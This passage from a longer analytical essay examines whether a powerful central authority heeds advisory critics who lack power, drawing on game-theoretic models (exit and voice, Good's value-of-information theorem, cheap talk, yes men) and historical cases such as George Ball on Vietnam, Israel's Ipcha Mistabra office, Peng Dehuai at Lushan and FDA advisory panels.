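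Suppose the government has abolished a tax allowance worth 1 to a surgeon. Staying without the allowance is worth 0 to her, a job abroad is worth 0.4, and complaining subtracts 0.2 from whatever she ends up with. If the government ignores her complaint, she will leave, because the job abroad is better than staying without the allowance. The government can predict this. Restoring the allowance and keeping her is worth 1.5 to the government, while keeping the money and losing her is worth 1, so it restores the allowance. Knowing this, she complains and ends up with 0.8, twice what she would have had by leaving at once.

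With other numbers she gets nothing back:

| Value to her of leaving (*E*) | Value to government of keeping her (*L*) | If ignored, she | Government's gain from yielding | Government's gain from ignoring her | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | leaves | 1.5 | 1 | She complains and the government yields |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | leaves | 0.6 | 1 | She leaves without complaining |
| −0.3 | 1.5 | stays | 1.5 | 2.5 | She stays and says nothing |

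The government yields only if the surgeon can credibly leave (*E* above 0) and it depends on her enough (*L* above 1). In the last row the government needs her as much as it did in the first, but it can ignore her because she has nowhere to go. Even when both conditions hold, she may leave without complaining. If the job abroad were worth 0.9, she would take it, although the government would have given in if she had complained.

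In a longer version of the game, the government also decides whether to take the benefit in the first place. It doesn't take the allowance from the surgeon in the first row, because it would only have to give it back after a quarrel. An observer will therefore hear little protest from either the most powerful citizens, who have no need to complain, or the weakest, who see no point in it.

Clark and colleagues apply this to East Germany, which many observers thought was stable and had little need for its citizens' support. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans had a way to leave, and crowds were soon protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. The government eventually opened the Berlin Wall, which showed that it had depended on its people all along and had been able to ignore them because they could not leave.

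A background threat also works only if its holder would be willing to carry it out. Donors of foreign aid often demand political reform and then pay whether or not it happens. Clark and colleagues cite research that found a link between aid and democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it, when donors needed their allies too much to cut them off. A government that yields without being persuaded has good reason to yield as little as it can, and the reforms that did follow were often superficial. Rulers allowed opposition parties but kept them weak.

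In the game, a complaint can succeed even if it is wrong. The surgeon gets her allowance back even if the allowance was unfair to everyone else. In another of the article's examples, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 were attentive to industries whose skilled people could go elsewhere, while preying on the general population. People who can make threats get heard, but they may not be the people who have found a mistake.

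### The reviewers' position in the game

The scientists in the review unit probably meet neither condition. If they resigned, they would find no employer beyond the authority's reach. They could work less hard, which also counts as leaving in the game, but a center that regards their reports as a nuisance would hardly miss the lost work. The second condition might hold for a reviewer who is the only person able to run the satellites.

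Uncertainty could help them a little. Suppose that the government values the surgeon at 1.5 but isn't sure whether she has a job abroad. Ignoring her gets it 1 if she leaves and 2.5 if she stays, so it does better to yield if it thinks the chance of her leaving is above two thirds. Clark and colleagues conclude that people with nowhere to go should avoid revealing it. Internal critics will find this hard, because their employer knows what else they could do.

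Voters in a world republic would meet both conditions, because voting for another party counts as leaving and a cabinet needs their votes to stay in power. Reviewers who were free to publish would have the same kind of audience as the Brazilian auditors.

The game also assumes a conflict of interest that the spraying programme may not involve. In the game, the government knows what it has taken from the surgeon and profits by keeping it. Hirschman had in mind an organisation that gets worse by accident and whose managers would fix the problem if they knew about it. Clark and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with him to this difference. The false monsoon model is closer to his case than to theirs.

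Suppose the authority believes that the programme is worth 1 to it, when the true figure is −3 because of the famine that will follow. If the report convinces the authority, it will cancel the programme even if the reviewers have no power. If the report does not, the authority sees the same choice as in the last row of the table and carries on spraying. The conditions on *E* and *L* are therefore needed only where persuasion fails, and they don't determine how often it would fail with an authority that really wanted to avoid a famine.

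### Can people with no way out make themselves heard?

In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), the political scientist Schoppa argues that Clark and colleagues neglect how people come to organise. Their game begins after a group has organised. He thinks people are most likely to organise when they cannot leave.

Schoppa borrows an example from Luis Medina, who writes on collective action, about a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or find a cheaper supply nearby. Protesting alone would be foolish, but protesting is worthwhile if enough others join in, and a sudden shock that affects everyone leads each person to expect that others will. Schoppa notes that protests followed attempts to raise petrol prices in at least nineteen countries after 2006. People who can't easily move away also get to know their neighbours, which makes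 it easier to get them to protest.

Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond well when people can leave very easily or can't leave at all, but poorly in between. If parents can move their children to a private school at some expense, the most dissatisfied will do so, and those who remain will be too few or too comfortable to organise. He offers this as a hypothesis and calls for experiments to test it. East Germany is a difficult case for the hypothesis, because its people were shut in for 28 years and kept fairly quiet for most of that time. He could answer that his argument assumes protest requires only a modest sacrifice, which was not true in East Germany.

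If Schoppa is right, a singleton might be a surprisingly good place for complaint, since nobody can leave it. But in his examples, complaints get much of their force from what an angry crowd could do. He grants that if the two sides are fighting over a fixed sum and both know all the facts, even an organised group must threaten to withdraw its loyalty, by rebelling or by voting the government out. If they don't know all the facts, the dictator can raise the price of water in stages and retreat at the first signs of unrest. The protests give him useful information, but only about how close he is to a revolt.

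A few dozen reviewers can't threaten a revolt, and if they went on strike, the spraying would continue with fewer interruptions. They could try to alert the hundreds of millions of people who depend on the monsoon. If those people stopped work in fields, ports and factories, they might seriously harm even an authority too strong to overthrow. But they would have to believe a technical report before the rains had failed. The shock that Schoppa expects to bring crowds together would come with the first bad harvest, when the reviewers' warning had lost most of its value.

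In another of Schoppa's examples, councillors didn't need to threaten rulers to be heard. He cites a 2020 study of early agricultural societies by Ahmed and Stasavage, which found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where they had trouble judging how much tax the peasants could bear, for instance because the soil varied from place to place. Rulers wanted the councillors' advice because they would lose revenue if they ignored it, since peasants who have to eat their seed corn pay no tax the following year.

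This is good support for the view that a decision-maker with the right aims will listen to powerless advisers. The rulers' aims were not especially kind, but here they happened to match what the peasants needed. The rulers also asked because they knew they were ignorant about the soil, whereas the world authority already has a model of the monsoon and believes it.

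## What a center does with criticism it is free to discard

The rulers who set up tax councils knew they were ignorant about the soil. In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker, however much it already knows, never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. A center that was ideal in his sense would read every critical report that might change its plans, and nobody would need the power to force it to.

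Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had published ten years earlier. Someone is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse will win, given only that a champion jockey will ride him, differs from the probability given much more evidence about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct for its evidence, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's answer that a person who looks at more evidence before choosing can expect to choose at least as well as they would without it.

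### Why free information can't hurt an ideal center

Suppose a center has several possible acts and several hypotheses about the world, and can read a report before it chooses. P(Hᵢ) is the probability it now gives to hypothesis i, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) is the chance of finding k in the report if that hypothesis is true, and uᵢⱼ is the payoff from act j if it is true. For each act and each finding, define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

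This is the part of act j's expected payoff that comes from the cases in which the report contains finding k. Good's theorem is then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected payoff of a center that reads the report and picks the best act for each finding. The right side is that of a center that doesn't read it and must pick one act for all findings. The first center does at least as well as the second because it can pick that same act whatever the finding. It does strictly better unless one act is best for every finding.

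The spraying programme shows the size of the gain. Suppose the center thinks a plan has a 0.8 probability of being good and a 0.2 probability of being bad. A good plan is worth 10, a bad one is worth −30, and cancelling is worth 0. Without advice, the center adopts the plan, because its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Now suppose a critic examines the plan, and that she flags 90% of bad plans but also 20% of good ones.

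| | Chance that this happens and the plan is good | Chance that this happens and the plan is bad | Contribution to expected payoff if the center adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flags the plan | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1.6 − 5.4 = −3.8 |
| Critic does not flag it | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 6.4 − 0.6 = 5.8 |

A center that ignores the critic gets both contributions, a total of 2. A center that weighs her flags correctly cancels the plan when she flags it and gets 0 + 5.8 = 5.8. Heeding all her flags is much better than ignoring them, even though nearly half are mistaken (16 in every 34).

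Good argued that his reason for collecting new evidence also applies to using the evidence one already has, because consulting one's own records is also an observation. A center that has had the monsoon report in a drawer for a year therefore has the same reason to read it, provided that reading it takes almost no effort.

### What Good took for granted

Good's theorem assumes a decision-maker who always picks the act with the highest expected payoff and updates its probabilities on evidence by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that the information is free and that looking at it doesn't change what the acts are worth. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first find out who the villain is. She rationally prefers not to know, because knowing would spoil the novel. In another case, someone has predicted whether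 you will look out of the window and has put money in one of two boxes accordingly. Human critics can create a similar problem, because they adjust their work to what they expect the center to do with it.

The expected benefit of evidence is also calculated from the center's own probabilities, which may be wrong. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, whom Torsell presents as a neglected forerunner of Good, gave two versions of the argument in 1931 for a person making a series of bets. In the first, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen, and showed that better evidence then brings actual winnings at least as large as without it. In the second, she dropped that assumption and could show only that the bettor's expected winnings, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, are at least as large. A center that trusts a false climate model can rely only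 on the second conclusion.

### How a shared error can make criticism harmful

The center that gets 5.8 knows how reliable its critic is. The world authority may not, if it thinks that the old rainfall records are worthless. That belief would be a shared error, meaning a false belief or bias that both produced a mistake and affects the judgment of criticism of it. (Researchers have measured something similar in language models.)

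Take 100 plans like the one above, 80 good and 20 bad. The critic flags 18 of the bad ones and 16 of the good ones. Suppose 15 of the 18 correct flags rest on old records and the other 3 on computer simulations, while all 16 mistaken flags rest on simulations. The center believes the simulations and disregards the records, so it heeds every mistaken flag but only one in six correct ones. The results are:

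- It adopts the 64 good plans that the critic did not flag and gains 640.
- It adopts the 2 bad plans that she missed and the 15 whose flags it dismisses, and loses 17 × 30 = 510.
- It cancels 16 good plans and 3 bad ones, for 0.

That leaves 130, or 1.3 per plan, which is less than the 2 it would have got with no critic. A rule that every flag stops a plan would bring the average back to 5.8. A center that knew how reliable each kind of evidence was would do better still. It would cancel the 15 plans with flags based on records and adopt the 19 with flags based on simulations, since 16 of those are good. That would bring in 800 − 150 = 650, or 6.5 per plan.

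The extreme split between records and simulations serves only to prove that criticism can leave a sincere center worse off. It is not evidence that this happens often. If the center heeds a share *m* of mistaken flags and a share *h* of correct ones, its payoff is 2 − 1.6*m* + 5.4*h*. Having a critic therefore lowers the center's payoff only if it is more than about 3.4 times as likely to heed a mistaken flag as a correct one. A center that heeded one flag in six at random would get about 2.6, compared with 2 without a critic, so a center that is merely hard to persuade wastes much of the advice but is not harmed by it.

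Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, found a related pattern among decision-makers who react to evidence in a consistent but incorrect way. In his example, a project gains 20 if it works and loses 30 if it fails, so it is worth starting only if the chance of success is above 60%. The chance is initially 50%, and a report either rules out success or raises the chance to about 56%. A center that reasons correctly declines in both cases and gets 0. A center that overreacts to the good news and puts the chance at 62.5% goes ahead and loses about 1.9 on average. With higher stakes, the loss from overreacting has no upper limit.

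Underreacting is safer. Drawing on earlier work, Whitmeyer explains that a person whose beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough never does worse with some information than with none. But such a person can do worse with a fuller report than with a rough one. Suppose a rough report either rules out success or puts its chance at 75%. After a 75% report, a center that moves only halfway from its old belief of 50% will settle on 62.5% and go ahead, and its average payoff over all reports is 5. A fuller report splits the 75% verdict into two equally likely ones, 62.5% and 87.5%. Both justify going ahead, but the center turns the lower figure into about 56% and declines, so its average payoff falls to about 4.6. Whitmeyer studies in most detail decision-makers who distort the correct probabilities in some fixed way. He proves that, for them, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information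 never hurts and sometimes helps.

He also considers how the decision-maker would judge its own choices. Some information always looks better than none by that standard, because the decision-maker changes course only when the new course seems better to it. The center with a payoff of 1.3 would therefore be pleased with its review unit, which has stopped nineteen plans that the center now believes were bad.

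### Advisers who want something different

So far the critic has reported whatever she found. Economists call a message cheap talk if it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and leaves the listener free to respond as it likes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the adviser and the listener want somewhat different things.

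Suppose the right cut in spraying could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every figure equally likely. Only the reviewers know this figure. The center wants to make exactly the right cut, while the reviewers are more cautious and want a cut 10 percentage points larger. If the center believed their exact figures, the reviewers would add 10 points to each. The center would realise this and subtract 10, so the reviewers would add 20, and soon the center could learn nothing from exact figures.

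The reviewers can still be credible if their reports are vague. According to the formula in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course (Wolitzky 2024), the most they can credibly convey is whether the right cut is below or above 30%. The center responds with the middle of the reported range, 15% or 65%. When the right cut is exactly 30%, the reviewers would like 40%, which is 25 points from either response, so they gain nothing by shifting the boundary. They could credibly report seven ranges if the two sides differed by only 1 point, but they could not credibly convey anything if the difference were 25 points.

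In this model, the center knows about the reviewers' caution and allows for it, but still makes the wrong cut much of the time. The reviewers would also be better off if they could commit to exact reports. Asking a second group can help. Wolitzky describes a case in which the center responds to any disagreement between two advisers with a decision that both dislike, so each does best to tell the truth if the other does. He adds that such a decision may not be available. The monsoon report escapes some of these difficulties because the center can check it against the rainfall records.

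An adviser can mislead even if she agrees with the center on nearly everything. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an adviser who ranks the projects as the center does but ignores what the center would gain by rejecting them all. If that gain is moderate, she leans towards recommending projects that look good on paper, even when she and the center would both be better off with a different one. A climate office that wanted some programme to go ahead might recommend the one that is easiest to defend over the best one.

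### Votes that management may ignore

Shareholder votes can be advisory or binding, so they allow a comparison between advice and power. Levit and Malenko (2011), in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, modelled votes that a company's management may disregard even when a majority supports the proposal. In their model, a nonbinding vote fails to convey shareholders' views when their interests differ enough from management's, while a binding vote always conveys some information.

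In the model, the shareholders' votes end up carrying no information, for roughly the following reason. Suppose 50 yes votes out of 100 would be enough to convince the shareholders that a proposal is good, but a reluctant management would want 70. A shareholder who has heard something bad about the proposal knows that her vote matters only if exactly 69 others vote yes. If their votes reflect what they know, the proposal is then almost certainly good despite what she has heard, so she votes yes. Everyone else reasons the same way, so management learns nothing from the total and is right to ignore it. In a binding vote decided at 50, her vote would matter only when the others were about evenly divided, and her own information would then be worth using.

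If this is right, taking away the power to decide can also destroy the information the decision-maker was supposed to weigh. The argument assumes that shareholders calculate in this way, though many probably just vote for what they like.

Levit and Malenko also found that nonbinding votes sometimes convey more information than binding ones, so shareholders might prefer their votes to be advisory. This is probably because managers whose aims are similar to the shareholders' can respond to the full tally, while a binding rule depends only on whether the vote passed a fixed threshold. An activist investor who threatens to replace the management can make a nonbinding vote more informative, but only if her interests differ substantially from those of the other shareholders.

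### Critics who earn more by agreeing

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that paying critics more for good work can lead them to tell a center what it already believes. Suppose a director offers a bonus for an accurate estimate of how much summer rain will be lost. The true figure won't be available for years, so she compares the estimate with her own guess of 2%. A scientist whose data point to 12% will earn more by reporting something closer to 2%, and if he knows her guess exactly, he does best to repeat it. This happens even though the director wants accuracy, not flattery, because she can only judge accuracy against her own belief.

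A flat salary would remove the scientist's reason to shade his figures, but also his financial reason to work hard. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty, and that the pull towards conformity probably leads to more centralised decisions. But Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a suitably designed contract can make the worker both work hard and report truthfully. If so, a center could have honest reviewers if it wanted them enough to design such a contract and stick to it.

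The economist Walter Block thought yes men were mainly a problem for governments. In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001), he argued that firms full of them lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face little or no such pressure. Evidence from American retail suggests that badly performing shops close, but it doesn't show whether yes men were the cause. Block's point would apply more strongly to a singleton.

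### Why search for mistakes that the center may overlook?

If finding mistakes takes work, a critic also has to decide how hard to look. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that gathering information takes effort and the adviser chooses what to gather. In this version, she tells the center everything she learns, so the center misses only what she didn't look for.

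Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The person with formal authority often lacks real authority. An overloaded boss who knows little about a project does best to approve the recommendation of a subordinate who knows more and wants roughly the same outcome. Reviewers with no formal power may therefore get their way on most questions, especially if the center is busy or has to decide quickly.

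The drawback appears when the boss does know something. Suppose a subordinate gains 1 if her favourite project goes ahead, and searching hard enough to find it with probability *e* reduces her payoff by *e*²/2. The boss finds his own favourite with probability 0.6, and it is worth 0.5 to her on average. If he makes the final decision, her search matters only in the 40% of cases where he has found nothing, so she chooses *e* = 0.4. If she makes it, a successful search gets her 1 and a failed one leaves her with an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from his suggestion. Success is then worth 0.7 more to her than failure, so she raises *e* to 0.7. In the full model, the boss also searches less once he has handed over the decision. She searches harder when she decides, but he sometimes has to accept a project he likes less.

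Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, in which everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer supervision improves behaviour. The Brazilian audits fit that description, but the review unit fits it less well because nobody yet knows what is wrong with the climate model. If the boss is likely to overrule the reviewers' findings, they have less reason to look.

The subordinate may also hold back information that would help her boss investigate. She will share it if his favourite project is worth more to her than the gain she can expect from her own search. In the example, his favourite is worth 0.5 to her and her expected gain is 0.4, so she shares it. If his favourite were worth only 0.3 to her, she would keep quiet and hope he learned nothing.

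### If everyone wants the same outcome

Suppose instead that the reviewers want exactly what the world authority wants, a cooler planet and no famine. They then have no reason to exaggerate, and in Wolitzky's account of cheap talk, an adviser with the same interests can reveal everything she knows. This isn't guaranteed, because if the center treats all reports as noise, the reviewers have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the center is then right to ignore them. But people with a common goal can probably resolve this by talking to each other.

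The other problems that come from conflicting interests shrink as well. Nonbinding votes fail only when the interests of management and shareholders differ. Reviewers who care only about the monsoon need no bonus to look for errors, so they have nothing to gain by repeating the director's guess. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the boss's favourite project is also the subordinate's, she searches just as hard whoever makes the final decision, and *e* is 0.4 either way with the numbers above.

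Shared error persists even when nobody lies, shirks or wants a different result, as in the case that produced the payoff of 1.3. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss overrules his subordinate only when he has actually found what he wants, whereas a center with a shared error can feel just as sure and be wrong. Even devoted reviewers may become discouraged, since they can expect the center to dismiss five out of six of their correct warnings. If they caught half as many bad plans and still raised the same mistaken flags, the center's payoff would drop from 1.3 to 0.85.

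The reviewers may also share the center's false belief. If they too think the old records are worthless, they won't raise the 15 flags based on records, leaving 3 correct flags and 16 mistaken ones. A center that knew this would do best to ignore all the flags, which would put it back at 2. Even honest advice from people who think exactly as the center does is then useless.

A defender of advisory criticism can reply that a center seeking the truth will learn from its record. It adopted 15 plans despite flags based on old rainfall data, and all 15 failed. If it kept count, it would soon trust such data without outside pressure. This reply works well for bridges and school timetables, where there are many plans and failures are easy to see. It helps less with a programme that covers the whole atmosphere and may have no predecessors. The center might also doubt the rain gauges for the same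 reason it doubted the old records.

A modest center could protect itself in advance by allowing for the chance that it is wrong about the records. Suppose it assigns probability *q* to the reviewers' report being sound and the plan being certain to fail, and assumes that otherwise the report is uninformative. Adopting the plan is then worth 2(1 − *q*) − 30*q*, which is negative when *q* exceeds one in sixteen. The center could therefore think the reviewers were very probably wrong and still have good reason to cancel. However, if it gave that much credit to every alarm about a plan with similar stakes, anyone who could write a plausible report could stop a sound plan. And if it is certain enough that the records are worthless, it will put *q* below one in sixteen and go ahead with the spraying.

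## How advisory critics have fared in governments, armies and regulators

Reviewers who think exactly as an authority does are of no use to it, so many organisations appoint someone to disagree. The Catholic Church began doing so in 1587, when it gave an official the job of arguing against each candidate for sainthood. People called him the devil's advocate, and the name now applies to anyone who argues against a plan at the group's request.

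### Does it help to appoint a dissenter?

In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocates. In many of them, participants read an expert's recommendation, with or without a critique of its assumptions, and then made forecasts or business decisions that the experimenters could score. Schwenk concluded that people who saw the critique did better than those who saw only the expert's advice. He found weaker support for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of this research. He too found that the experiments favour the devil's advocate, although case studies of real organisations suggest that dialectical inquiry works.

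A devil's advocate can also bring out facts that a group would otherwise overlook. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which each member of a team had a clue that the others lacked, and the team could find the best option only by combining the clues. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they had more personal conflict.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters if a dissenter is sincere. She described two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. The participants all favoured a low sum. The experimenters controlled all the messages and led each participant to believe that two of the others agreed with her. In some groups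 the remaining person appeared to agree too. In others that person appeared to argue for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical wording in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they already held, and seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

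Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The first one's own opinion was unknown, the second was known to disagree with the position she argued, and the third was known to believe it. All four followed the same script through eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter increased the number and quality of these solutions. The devil's advocate who believed her own arguments did no better than the other two, although she differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the role.

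These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and neither showed that sincere dissent leads to better decisions. There is no correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering, and a group that thinks of ten solutions may still choose a bad one. The results are also compatible with Schwenk's, because a critique can contain useful facts even if the reader resents the person who was told to write it.

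Other experiments suggest that real disagreement works better than assigned disagreement, but that the two can be combined. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members had disagreed from the start were less inclined to seek only information that supported their preferred option. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this bias less. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups repeatedly divide money between two alternatives. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate tended less to keep backing a losing choice.

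Fjermestad points out that leadership is missing from the experiments. The people who hear the criticism usually make the decision together, and their careers rarely depend on the original plan. The studies therefore provide a good deal of evidence on whether criticism improves the thinking of people who are prepared to consider it, but little on how it affects an authority that can hear the critic out and then ignore the advice.

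Requiring people to use methods such as devil's advocacy does not ensure that they will. A 2004 American law requires intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, which include devil's advocacy. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, judged the evidence for devil's advocacy moderate to strong. But a third of the 80 analysts he surveyed at one agency said they never used any structured technique. Analysts who had been trained in the techniques or thought them valuable were more likely to use them, while time pressure made no clear difference.

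### The dissenter whom Johnson kept on

James C. Thomson Jr., an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House until 1966, watched an administration turn a sincere dissenter into a devil's advocate. In his 1968 Atlantic article *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he called this the domestication of dissenters. His main example was George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department.

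Under Secretary of State George Ball had argued since 1964 that the United States could not win in Vietnam. In July 1965 he urged President Lyndon Johnson to cut the country's losses before it committed a large army. Johnson listened to him at length, but later that month announced that he would raise the number of troops from 75,000 to 125,000. By 1968 there were more than half a million.

According to Thomson, Ball's colleagues encouraged him to be the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, which let him feel he had done his duty and let them feel they had heard the other side. Ball wrote in his memoirs that Johnson used the label to explain Ball's dissent to outsiders who might hear of it. If Nemeth's results also hold in cabinet meetings, the label may have reduced Ball's influence, even though everyone knew he meant what he said.

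Thomson also described the effectiveness trap, in which an official keeps quiet about one mistake so that colleagues will listen to him about the next, then keeps quiet about that one for the same reason. Resignation would have been a way out, but Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, noted that American officials are extremely reluctant to resign in protest. Drawing on Thomson's account, he thought the official dissenter gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign, in advance because he may speak only as a loyal member of the team. His colleagues can also easily discount his objections because they know what he is going to say.

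Johnson suffered no penalty for ignoring Ball in 1965. Ball stayed for another year and left without a public quarrel. The threat of losing the next election made Johnson less willing to take Ball's advice, because he remembered how Republicans had blamed Democrats for "losing" China to the communists and expected the same treatment if South Vietnam fell. Voters eventually turned against the war, and in March 1968, after a poor result in the New Hampshire primary, Johnson announced that he would not run again. His successor kept American troops in Vietnam until 1973.

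Johnson may not have needed persuading. In May 1964 he told his national security adviser, in a telephone call he recorded, that he did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for but did not see how to get out. Since he already believed much of Ball's argument, a better one might have made no difference. Thomson was a critic of the war, and his article is one insider's view of how the others felt. But there is no dispute that Johnson received Ball's memoranda and still sent the troops.

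### Israel's office for contrary opinions

Israel's military intelligence directorate failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, largely because its analysts were sure that Egypt would not go to war without better aircraft and missiles. The directorate then set up a small, permanent review department to argue against its assessments. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

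The office had better access than most internal critics. According to a 2007 Brookings Institution paper by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, the office employed experienced officers, criticised other departments' work and wrote papers arguing for the contrary view. Those papers went straight to the head of the directorate and the main decision-makers, so nobody in between could withhold them.

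On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. According to summaries of its own inquiries that the Israeli army published in February 2025, people throughout the army had believed for many years that Hamas did not want a large war and could not carry out a large invasion. The army had obtained a Hamas plan for such an invasion, which the army called Jericho Wall, but had treated it as an aspiration. In November 2025 a panel of former officers led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, which had reviewed the army's inquiries, also described a long-standing failure that went well beyond one night or one officer.

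Those findings concern the shared belief much more than one small office's papers. The office may have shared the belief and so offered no criticism to discard, or it may have challenged the belief without persuading its readers. At least one critic outside the office got a direct answer. According to emails that The New York Times reported in November 2023, a signals intelligence analyst warned that July that a Hamas exercise closely matched the Jericho Wall plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but told her that the scenario was imaginary.

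Few centers have had more reason to listen. Nobody in the directorate stood to gain from a surprise attack. Its head in 1973 had lost his post over the failure to foresee that year's attack, and his successors knew it. Aharon Haliva, who led the directorate in 2023, announced his resignation the following April. If the people in charge ignored a sound warning, they were likely to lose their careers, and many other people were likely to lose their lives. But that threat could influence only officers who thought the warning might be sound, because those who were sure no attack was coming would not fear being blamed for missing it.

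The office may have prevented other mistakes unnoticed, since an attack that analysts foresee and the army deters prompts no inquiry. A critic with binding power might not have done better. Even if the office could have put the army on alert whenever it disagreed with an assessment, it would have needed to disagree on the right day, and the army would soon have tired of the false alarms.

### A letter at Lushan

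Peng Dehuai, China's defence minister, had a harsher reception than Ball. In July 1959 Communist Party leaders met at Lushan to review the Great Leap Forward. This was Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years by moving peasants into huge communes and having them make steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials had reported harvests far above the real ones, and the state used those reports to decide how much grain to take.

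Peng had travelled through the countryside and did not believe the figures. On 14 July he wrote Mao a private letter that praised the campaign's achievements, then criticised the exaggerated reports and the waste of the steel drive. He blamed "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". Mao circulated the letter to the conference and attacked it in a speech on 23 July. He said that if the army followed Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another one. The Central Committee condemned Peng and three officials who had sided with him as an anti-party clique. In September, Lin Biao took over Peng's ministry.

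The criticism seems to have made the policy worse. In the months before the Lushan conference, Mao himself had been cutting steel targets and telling officials to stop exaggerating. After the conference, the party pushed ahead with the communes and began a campaign against "right opportunists" that hit more than three million people. Officials who knew that people were starving had reason to keep quiet, because they had seen a marshal punished for mentioning it. By official figures, the grain harvest fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and about 144 million in 1960, yet the state took almost 40% of the 1959 crop. Historians' estimates of deaths in the famine run from about 15 million to 45 million or more, and most of the deaths came after the conference.

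Mao suffered almost no consequences at the time for ignoring Peng. No voter or court could hold him to account, and the men who might have united against him voted to condemn Peng instead. The later consequences were modest. By 1962 the scale of the famine had obliged Mao to criticise himself before thousands of officials and to leave much of the daily work of government to others. He kept his position, and within a few years he had purged several of the people who had taken over that work.

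Since Mao had already accepted some of the same facts, he probably objected less to Peng's criticisms than to the challenge he saw in them. Peng commanded an army and had just toured the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. A few days after he wrote the letter, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly disparaged communes. A ruler in Mao's place could easily read honest advice as the start of a coup. A critic with some power of its own may be harder to ignore, but an insecure ruler also has more reason to destroy it. The review unit in the spraying example commands nobody, so its advice would at least not look like the start of a coup.

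All three cases are famous because terrible things followed. Historians don't write books about advisers who were rightly ignored, so such cases can't show how often centers discard good advice. Bodies that give advice regularly and keep a record of it provide better evidence of that.

### Panels that the FDA usually follows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, often puts difficult applications to committees of outside experts. The experts read the evidence, question the company in public and vote. Their vote is advisory, and the agency also chooses the questions and decides whether to call a meeting at all. (If it approves or rejects a new type of drug without consulting a committee, it has to state its reasons.)

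Daval and colleagues, in JAMA Health Forum in 2023, compared FDA advisory committees' votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later decisions. Among drugs seeking first approval, the FDA approved 97% of those that a committee supported and turned down 67% of those that it opposed. The agency was therefore much more likely to overrule a negative vote than a positive one. Aaron Kesselheim, a coauthor, had resigned from a committee in protest, though the figures are simple counts from public documents.

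High agreement doesn't prove that the committee influenced the agency. Suppose 80% of drugs deserve approval, and the agency and the committee each independently judge 90% of drugs correctly. Both will say yes to 65% of all drugs, and the committee will say yes to 74%, so the agency will approve 88% of the drugs the committee supports. Both will say no to 17%, and the committee will say no to 26%, so the agency will reject 65% of the drugs the committee opposes. These hypothetical rates are close to the real ones, even though the committee has no influence in the example. The agency also overrules a no more often than a yes, without any bias, because most of the drugs are good.

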